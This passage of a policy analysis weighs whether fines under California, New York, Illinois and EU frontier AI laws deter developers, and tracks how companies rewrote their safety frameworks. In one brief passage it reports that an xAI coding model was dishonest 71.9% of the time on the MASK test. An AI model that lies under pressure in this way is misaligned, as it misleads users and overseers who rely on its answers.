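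Additional violations make a bigger difference in the case of the hidden incident. With only one violation, even a certain fine would not be enough to deter the developer. If the developer also lied about the incident in public, California's maximum would be $2 million, and a 63% chance of paying it would be enough.

### Illinois keeps the same caps but adds audits

Illinois copied New York's amounts in Senate Bill 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 7, 2026. According to a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the state's attorney general can seek them. The $50 billion developer that released its model early would therefore face at most $1 million for one violation,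 the same as in California or New York.

The main difference is the chance of getting caught. From 2028, large frontier developers must hire an independent auditor every year and give it access to unredacted documents. The auditor must identify material departures from the law, and the developer must send the audit report to the attorney general, according to the law firm Cooley. A developer that doesn't hire an auditor can also owe a penalty, according to the law firm Akerman.

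Audits could increase the chance that the state learns of a broken framework promise. If they raised it from 50% to 95%, and the other chances stayed at 40% and 60%, p would rise from 12% to about 23%. The expected penalty for the early release would nearly double, to $228,000, but the gain would still be 54 times as large. Audits would do more to discourage violations that save the developer less money, such as skipping a test that costs $200,000 to run.

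The industry's response to the bill is consistent with this. OpenAI and Anthropic supported it, evidently undeterred by fines of this size. The opponents Akerman quotes, including CCIA and the Chamber of Progress, complained mostly about untested auditors and missing standards rather than the size of the fines.

Cooley says the whole law takes effect on January 1, 2028, while Latham & Watkins says it takes effect on January 1, 2027, and that the audits and certain other duties start a year later. Latham's account is probably right, because it distinguishes the law's effective date from the later start of particular duties.

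A developer could eventually owe penalties in all three states for one release, up to a combined $3 million for a single violation. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, has described a strategy of passing a series of similar state laws, according to Akerman. If all 50 states adopted a $1 million cap, the early release could cost up to $50 million in penalties. A 25% chance of paying that full amount would make the expected penalty $12.5 million, slightly more than the $12.3 million gain.

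### The European Union's 3%

The European Union ties its maximum fine to a company's revenue. Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose AI model up to 3% of its total worldwide revenue in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's power to impose these fines began on August 2, 2026, a year after the duties took effect. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

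For the $50 billion developer, 3% is $1.5 billion, which is 1,500 times California's cap for one violation. A company with turnover below €500 million faces the fixed maximum of €15 million, because 3% of its turnover would be less than that.

A 0.8% chance of paying the $1.5 billion maximum is enough to outweigh a $12.3 million gain. If the Commission imposed only a tenth of the maximum, the chance would need to be about 8%, which is still below the 12% assumed for the American laws.

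The comparison is inexact because the European duties are different. The EU requires providers of the most capable models to assess and mitigate systemic risks. A provider could break that rule by lacking a safeguard it never promised, but might not break it just by failing to keep a promise. To impose a fine, the Commission must also show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, which neither American penalty clause explicitly requires. The Commission can also order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, which may be a greater threat than the fine if the release is profitable.

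A maximum based on the previous year's turnover can also lag far behind a fast-growing company's current revenue. Anthropic's revenue was $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and $17 billion in the same quarter of 2026, according to Nolan. Three percent of annualized revenue would be $168 million at the 2025 rate and about $2 billion at the 2026 rate.

### The bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three major frontier AI proposals before Congress in early December 2026: the revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The comparison focuses on these powers and gives no figures for fines.

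| Law or proposal | Maximum fine for the $50 billion developer's early release, counted as one violation | Power to stop the release |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million | Not in the penalty clause |
| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million, or $3 million for a later violation | Not in the penalty clause |
| Illinois's SB 315 | $1 million, or $3 million for a later violation | Not among the penalties the law firms describe |
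| EU AI Act | $1.5 billion | Yes |
| SAFE, MONITOR and FRONTIER proposals | No amount in the comparison by Hashim and colleagues | Yes |

A power to block models deters by reducing the gain from breaking the law, while a fine only adds a cost. If the government stopped the early release after three days, the developer would have made about $1.2 million instead of $12.3 million. Under the MONITOR Act, a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, so it would have trouble profiting from an unapproved release.

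The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. A company's payments would then depend on the damage its model caused, which could be far more than $1 million. Most of the bill's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

One of the bills, the FRONTIER Act, could also make concealment riskier. California and New York both require a loss of control to involve death or injury before it counts as a reportable incident. *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026), a July summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan, lists "loss of control" as reportable without mentioning death or injury. The sponsor has since revised the bill.

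An older Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, does rely on fines. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in 2025 to require a federal evaluation of advanced models before deployment. A developer that deployed a model without taking part would owe at least $1 million a day. After thirty days the fine would be at least $30 million, which would outweigh the $12.3 million gain if the developer thought it had more than a 41% chance of paying. A developer could reasonably expect that, because a company can't easily hide a public release from the agency that was supposed to evaluate the model.

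None of these proposals is law, and all will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January unless their sponsors reintroduce them. The three newer proposals would leave stronger state laws in place. The White House is also pushing for outside audits without new legislation. Its "SI Force" has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31, according to Hashim and colleagues. If state attorneys general see the auditors' findings, p could rise in California and New York too.

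### Why tie a fine to revenue?

The gain from an early release usually grows with the company, because a better model brings in more money for a developer that already has many customers. A fixed cap doesn't grow with it. In the example above, the gain equals 0.0247% of yearly revenue (a 2% increase in sales, for 30 of 365 days, at a 15% margin). Applying that rate to developers of different sizes, with a 12% chance of paying the maximum for one violation, gives these results:

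| Yearly revenue | Gain from releasing 30 days early | Expected penalty with a $1 million cap | Expected penalty with a 3% cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $123,000 | $120,000 | $1.8 million |
| $5 billion | $1.23 million | $120,000 | $18 million |
| $50 billion | $12.3 million | $120,000 | $180 million |

With the fixed cap, the penalty outweighs the gain only for developers with less than about $487 million in revenue, and the two state laws don't apply their penalties to companies that small. With a percentage cap, both the gain and the fine grow in proportion to revenue, so a fine that deters a small developer also deters a large one.

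In this example, a fine of about 0.2% of revenue would be enough, a lower percentage than Europe's. That would be about $103 million for the developer with $50 billion in revenue. For a developer at the $500 million threshold, a $1 million fine is about the same share of revenue.

A revenue-based fine can also penalize companies that are losing money. OpenAI had an operating loss of $13.5 billion last quarter, according to Landymore, so a fine based on its profits would have been zero. The vetoed SB 1047 instead tied its penalties to the cost of computing power, so they too would have grown with the scale of a developer's work.

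### The case against

Becker thought a fine should reflect the harm an offense does, adjusted upward for the chance that the offender escapes punishment. On this view, a late report from Alphabet does no more harm than the same report from a smaller company, so Alphabet shouldn't pay more for it. If fines are much higher than the harm, companies will be too cautious. They might delay useful models, send the state too many reports of minor incidents or, most seriously, remove every specific promise from their frameworks.

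This argument is strongest for routine paperwork and weaker for a developer that conceals a dangerous capability, because the possible harm includes mass deaths. Nobody can say in advance how much harm the concealment will do, and the damage could exceed what the company can pay. A fine based on the developer's gain is at least easier to estimate.

Revenue can also be a poor measure of the gain. Advertising brought in 98% of Meta's revenue last quarter. At that quarter's pace, a 3% fine over Muse Wonder, which Mark Zuckerberg called the company's first frontier model, would be nearly $8 billion, mostly because of Facebook and Instagram. For Anthropic, which depends far more on selling AI, the fine for the same breach would be about $2 billion. Legislators could avoid this by counting only revenue from the model involved, but companies would then have a reason to assign that revenue to other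 products. Alternatively, a court could order a developer to surrender the profits from the breach, as California is asking a court to do in its suit against OpenAI under the Unfair Competition Law.

The objection about disproportion concerns innocent mistakes. Three percent of $50 billion is $1.5 billion, an absurd maximum for a report that is one day late. A court could order much less, but the company would face years of uncertainty, and a constitutional challenge would be more likely to succeed. Legislators could keep a low fixed cap for harmless errors and use a percentage only for knowing concealment or serious breaches of a framework. The July 2025 version of SB 53 made a similar distinction, though with fixed amounts.

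Higher fines might also make cases harder to settle. A developer that might owe $1 million may prefer to settle, while one that might owe $1.5 billion could justify fighting a small team of state lawyers for years. The attorney general might then bring fewer cases or lose more of them, which would lower p. A developer that missed a reporting deadline would also have more reason to stay silent, unless courts gave it credit for coming forward late.

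This would cancel the benefit of a higher fine only if p fell as fast as F rose. If a tenfold increase in the fine cut the chance of paying from 12% to 6%, the expected penalty would still be five times as high. Large sums also don't always prevent a settlement. Meta recorded a $9.89 billion charge in the third quarter of 2026 over an August agreement with state attorneys general, who had sued over social media and teenagers' mental health, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026). The charge was nearly 10,000 times SB 53's cap for one violation and took 43% of the operating profit Meta would otherwise have reported.

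## Do modest fines change what large companies do?

Companies sometimes respond to small fines more strongly than Becker's comparison of fines and profits would predict, especially after they see a regulator collect one. The evidence for this comes from other fields, because no state appears to have collected a penalty under a frontier AI law. The clearest change since SB 53 took effect is in the wording of developers' safety frameworks, and some of the new wording would make a violation harder to prove.

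### One fine and many paper mills

The most encouraging evidence comes from *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005), a study of 217 large American pulp and paper mills, which had to report their water pollution every month. Between 1988 and 1996, the mills broke their limits on two common pollutants 423 times, but regulators imposed only 24 fines, which averaged $48,000 (a little over $100,000 in today's money).

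That works out to about one fine for every 18 violations, or roughly $2,700 per violation. Yet in the year after a fine, the probability of a violation fell by about two-thirds across the state, and the fined mill improved only slightly more than its neighbors. Shimshack and Ward attribute this to managers not knowing how strict a regulator is until they see it punish someone. The effect on other mills shrank to about 27% in the second year.

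Whether regulators issued a fine mattered much more than how large it was. A 1% larger fine reduced the probability of a violation by only 0.11%, so doubling a fine would reduce violations by roughly another 7%. Formal warnings and orders that cost mills no money had no detectable effect.

Regulators didn't time their fines at random, so a tougher agency or a change in local politics could explain part of the drop. Shimshack and Ward adjusted for differences between mills and for changes over time, but their data included only 24 fines, from eight regulators. They also relied on the mills' own reports, though they found no sign that mills reported differently when an inspector was present.

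A first SB 53 penalty might have a similar effect on other developers, since the law covers so few companies that all of them would quickly hear about it. But the mills sent regulators monthly measurements, and employees who falsified them risked prison. A skipped safety test leaves no comparable public record. Mills could also avoid many violations through better maintenance, which costs far less than delaying a major AI model. The study is therefore better evidence that a fine would reduce late reports than that it would lead a developer to delay a profitable release.

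Larger companies may also need more than inspections to make them comply. *When and why do plants comply?* (2005) examines air pollution at 116 paper mills from 1979 to 1990. It finds that mills owned by larger firms responded less to inspections than other mills did, and more to other enforcement actions. The maximum penalty can matter too. In a study that Shimshack and Ward review, Stafford found that hazardous-waste violations fell after the government raised the maximum.

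### When parents paid to be late

A small fine can also make behavior worse. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, in *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), studied ten day-care centers in Haifa, Israel. After four weeks of observation, six of the centers began fining parents 10 shekels, less than $3, for picking up a child more than ten minutes late. Late pickups roughly doubled at those centers and changed little at the other four. They stayed at the higher rate even after the six centers dropped the fine.

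One explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping teachers waiting and came to see the extra time as a service they could buy. Another is that they hadn't known how a center might react to lateness, and the fine showed them that the worst consequence was a small fine.

The second explanation fits frontier AI better. Before SB 53, a company that broke a safety promise couldn't know the consequences, but now its lawyers can point to a $1 million maximum. However, an attorney general must publicly accuse a company of breaking the law, whereas the day-care centers just added the fine to the monthly bill. The AI statutes also leave other legal claims in place, so a company could face consequences beyond the $1 million penalty. A study of ten day-care centers is weak evidence about how a corporation with a legal department would behave, but it is a good reason not to assume that a small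 fine is harmless.

### Does a violation damage a company's reputation?

A $1 million fine could still deter a company if customers and investors punished the violation much more heavily than the fine did. They do this in some fields but hardly at all in others.

*The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) examined 585 companies that US securities regulators pursued for misreporting their finances between 1978 and 2002. Legal penalties averaged $23.5 million per company. The reputational loss, meaning the fall in a company's value from expected lower sales and higher financing costs, was more than 7.5 times as large. This estimate is the total fall in market value minus the legal penalties and the amount by which the false accounts had inflated the share price, so any other bad news that emerged at the same time could have raised it.

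Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly found almost the opposite for pollution in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (2005). They studied public companies accused of environmental violations between 1980 and 2000. The companies' market value fell, but only by about as much as they paid in legal penalties and related costs, so they suffered little or no reputational loss.

The difference probably depends on who is harmed. Deceived investors and lenders demand better terms or leave, but a factory's customers get the same product whether or not it pollutes a river.

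Frontier AI has some of both. A bank might stop using a model if the developer lied about its security, but the bank has little reason to care about a late report to OES. Catastrophic risks fall mostly on people who aren't customers, so the pollution study is probably the closer comparison. OpenAI's revenue rose sharply in the quarter when it disclosed the Hugging Face hack. Revenue might have grown faster without the hack, but customers evidently didn't leave in large numbers.

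Fines for breaking the European Union's data-protection law seem to hurt companies more. Adrian Ford and colleagues found in *The impact of GDPR infringement fines on the market value of firms* (2023) that share prices fell by about 1% in the three days after a fine was announced. In most cases, the loss in market value was far larger than the fine. One percent of OpenAI's reported $1.25 trillion valuation would be $12.5 billion.

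That comparison probably overstates the effect of an SB 53 penalty. The sample was small, and European privacy fines can reach 4% of worldwide revenue, so investors may have worried about a much larger fine next time. Investors in an AI developer would have less to fear from a second $1 million penalty. The study also measured share prices, not whether the companies protected data better afterward.

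### What else could a violation cost?

A company's legal fees could exceed the fine. If outside lawyers spent 2,000 hours on a case at $1,000 an hour, the company would pay them $2 million, twice California's maximum fine for one violation.

A developer could also lose contracts if business or government customers stopped trusting it. Officials can hurt a developer more by stopping its sales than by fining it. In June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model within days of its release, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The department cited national security, not a broken safety promise, but the order shows how vulnerable developers are to officials with that power. Companies also don't always choose the most profitable option. Anthropic had earlier given up a Pentagon contract over concerns about autonomous weapons and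 domestic surveillance.

Investors might never learn about a small penalty from a company's filings. Public companies must disclose material legal proceedings. For environmental cases brought by a government, federal rules require disclosure if sanctions could reach $300,000, or a higher threshold of up to $1 million that the company chooses. AI safety cases have no such threshold, so a company with billions in revenue could argue that a $1 million penalty is too small to disclose. It would have more trouble leaving out a case that threatened a major product.

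Employees may care more than customers do about a developer's safety practices. In 2024, Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's research on controlling superhuman AI, resigned and publicly criticized the company's safety culture. He joined Anthropic the same month. Losing a few senior researchers to a competitor could easily cost a developer more than $1 million.

An incident can also lead to stricter laws. After the Hugging Face hack, even OpenAI asked California to expand SB 53.

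Most of these costs arise when the public learns about the conduct, so a fine adds to them only if the case reveals something new. A developer that expects to keep an incident secret can discount nearly all of them. Filing a confidential incident report makes little difference unless the state acts on it.

### Do the laws reward vague promises?

Both states penalize a developer for breaking its own framework, so each specific promise in it is one the developer could be penalized for breaking. A vague promise, such as one to "consider all relevant evidence", would be hard to break.

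Even a small fine could encourage companies to make vaguer promises, because deleting a sentence costs them almost nothing. In the earlier example of a model released 30 days early, the expected penalty was far too small to make the company delay the release, but it would give a company lawyer enough reason to remove the promise to wait for safeguards.

Developers' descriptions of SB 53 give some reason to expect little change. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it wrote that the requirements would formalize practices that it and many other developers already followed. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve companies with published safety policies before the law took effect. If the law only made those policies binding, companies could have kept them and accepted the risk of a penalty.

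At least two companies instead wrote separate documents to comply with the law. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework shortly before SB 53 took effect and kept its older policy, which it still calls "voluntary" in *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Brittney Gallagher of the Midas Project, the group that accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, considers the legal document much thinner. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, she objects that it defines levels of risk without binding the company to particular safeguards at each level.

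OpenAI similarly announced a separate framework for legal compliance on May 28, 2026. The *Frontier Governance Framework* is "designed to meet the baseline legal requirements" of California's law and the European Union's. OpenAI (2026) said its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and included practices that go beyond the law.

The split matters because the Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, according to Fortune, was that OpenAI had ignored safeguards in the Preparedness Framework. A similar complaint today would have to start with the new document, under which "a holistic judgment" determines whether a model has crossed a risk threshold. OpenAI promises there not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, but the company decides what is acceptable.

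If Anthropic or OpenAI falsely told the public that it had followed a voluntary policy, the attorney general could still seek a penalty under SB 53 for a materially false statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk. But quietly breaking a promise that appears only in the voluntary policy would no longer violate the company's duty to follow its framework.

### What the companies added and removed

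The earlier versions in this table are those listed in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025). The entries on Google DeepMind and Meta rely on the institute's 2026 index.

| Company | Main version before 2026 | Later version | Added or made firmer | Dropped or softened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2, May 2025 | Compliance framework, December 2025; policy 3.0, February 2026 | Regular reports on overall risk; a public list of safety goals | Implied promise to pause; stronger security at higher risk levels |
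| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2, April 2025 | Separate legal framework, May 2026 | A legal document that also covers manipulation and incident response | Pledge to pause |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.0, September 2025 | Updated framework | Manipulation, misalignment and internal use | Pledge to pause |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework 1.1, July 2025 | Fuller framework by mid-2026 | More detail on identifying risks; loss of control | Pledge to pause |
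| xAI | Risk Management Framework, August 2025 | New frameworks, December 2025 and June 2026 | Manipulation; a full risk assessment every year | Both numerical limits on releasing a model |

SB 53's penalties probably had little influence on Google DeepMind's additions. Version 3.0 already covered all three subjects, and the company published it a week before Newsom signed the law.

Anthropic made the most-discussed change. Its old policy implied that it would stop developing and deploying models if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that the February 2026 version removed this language. Protecting model weights from theft by governments became a recommendation for the whole industry. However, Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised to publish a report on its models' overall risk every three to six months. These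 reports appear broadly consistent with the summaries that SB 53 requires, so the law may have encouraged Anthropic to add them.

xAI is the best example of a measurable promise that disappeared. xAI (2025) published a framework that August with two numerical limits, which the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) also recorded. A model could answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. It also had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares a model's normal answers with its answers under pressure to lie.

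A week later, according to Gallagher, the company released a coding model that scored 71.9% for dishonesty, and it argued that the second limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. SB 53 wasn't yet in force. If it had been, an attorney general could have compared the score with the limit and had a fairly simple case.

xAI kept both limits in its first framework for SB 53, dated December 30, 2025. xAI (2026) removed them six months later. Its June framework bases the final decision on "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". The company promises to proceed only if a model's risks are "acceptable" but gives no number that an outsider could check.

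Several sentences in that document match OpenAI's May framework almost word for word. Both companies promise, for example, to "review the risk tiers for each systemic risk category". OpenAI lists tiers for three of its four categories, while xAI doesn't list any. Both companies were writing for the same European code of practice, which may explain some of the shared language.

### Were fines the reason?

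Competition explains the loss of the pause pledges better than SB 53 does. Anthropic argued that if it stopped while others continued, less careful companies would take the lead. It had already moved its legal obligations into a separate document, so it didn't need to weaken the voluntary policy to avoid a penalty for breaking its framework. In October 2024, almost a year before SB 53 became law, it had also revised the policy in a way that gave it more room to lower its safeguards in response to competitors.

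Anthropic had another reason to change the policy. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, said the old version created "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked dangerous capabilities, because finding them could force a costly delay. Gallagher takes this as evidence that companies can't be trusted to write their own rules. Williams and Freund are more sympathetic and think it is better for a company to admit that a promise is unrealistic than to leave it in place and not follow it. Both interpretations would still apply if SB 53 had no penalties.

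European law is a strong rival explanation for the new legal documents. OpenAI wrote its framework for both California and Europe, and xAI's June version uses European terms throughout. Both documents appeared in the three months before the European Commission gained its power to fine providers. If fear of fines shaped the wording, the European fines are the more likely cause because they are much larger.

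Companies' safety frameworks were also vague before any of these penalties applied. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, the lowest score was 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted every leading practice already used by a peer would have scored 51%. The criteria measured the quality of the documents, not whether companies followed them.

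The best evidence that the laws affected how companies write promises is the separate legal documents, which both companies said they wrote to meet legal requirements. xAI's removal of its limits is also consistent with such an effect, but it is harder to attribute to California's law because the company kept the limits when SB 53 took effect. The changes at Google DeepMind and Meta provide little evidence for or against an effect.

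### Can the required topics prevent empty frameworks?

Both states require a developer's framework to cover ten subjects, so a developer can't comply by publishing an empty one. This requirement probably helped broaden the newer documents. OpenAI's legal framework covers security for unreleased model weights and how the company investigates incidents, and xAI added a section on reporting incidents to the authorities.

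Companies can cover a subject more easily than they can make a firm promise about it, and, as the Carnegie Endowment notes, SB 53 lets them choose their own standards. The attorney general could argue that xAI's framework doesn't comply because it mentions thresholds without defining them. xAI could reply that describing how it gathers and weighs evidence is enough. That reply would be weaker in New York, which requires more detail.

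How much detail California should expect is still unsettled. The November report by Ziosi and others lists it among the decisions that will shape how the state manages AI risks for years. Developers can weaken their frameworks, but they must publish and justify any material change, which makes doing so embarrassing.

Gallagher proposes that companies no longer write their own standards. In American accounting, an independent board supervised by a federal regulator writes the rules, and a company can't lower its own standard before an audit. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who has since joined OpenAI, has argued that AI is changing too quickly for government to define the best standards. An independent technical body could partly meet that objection, but it would still have to update its rules as quickly as the models changed.

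### Has anyone measured compliance?

No organization appears to have published a score for compliance with SB 53 itself. According to Gallagher's summary, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that outside assessments of whether companies follow their frameworks remain limited. The Midas Project checks individual releases and publishes the apparent violations it finds, but it doesn't score every company on every duty.

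One of its cases concerns Google, which released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model for difficult reasoning, on February 12, 2026. Deep Think scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after a material increase in performance. A spokesperson first said that the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, then added that Google had done further safety tests. A week later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation, and Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had already been running on that model.

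If so, Google may have released a new frontier model seven days before publishing the required transparency report. But the evidence is circumstantial, and Google might have tested the model properly without publishing the results. An attorney general could settle the question by demanding the release records.

The Future of Life Institute comes closer to a systematic assessment. For its July 2026 index, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public evidence and a survey that five of the companies answered. The institute averaged the experts' grades in six areas, including safety frameworks.

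| Company | Overall grade, winter 2025 | Overall grade, summer 2026 | Safety framework grade, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ | C- |
| xAI | D | F | D |

Among these five companies, only Meta's overall grade rose between the two editions, while OpenAI's and xAI's fell. The index isn't a good test of SB 53, so this poor result in the law's first months is only weak evidence against it. The institute added indicators on military use and major safety incidents in the summer edition, so the grades aren't fully comparable. A grade for safety practices also doesn't show whether a company kept its promises or filed its reports on time.

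The institute campaigns to reduce risks from AI, and one of the seven reviewers, Sneha Revanur, runs Encode, which sponsored SB 53. A developer would certainly raise both facts if an attorney general tried to use the index in court, though neither makes the grades wrong. The institute also stopped collecting evidence on June 3, 2026, so its D for xAI's framework predates the version without numerical limits.
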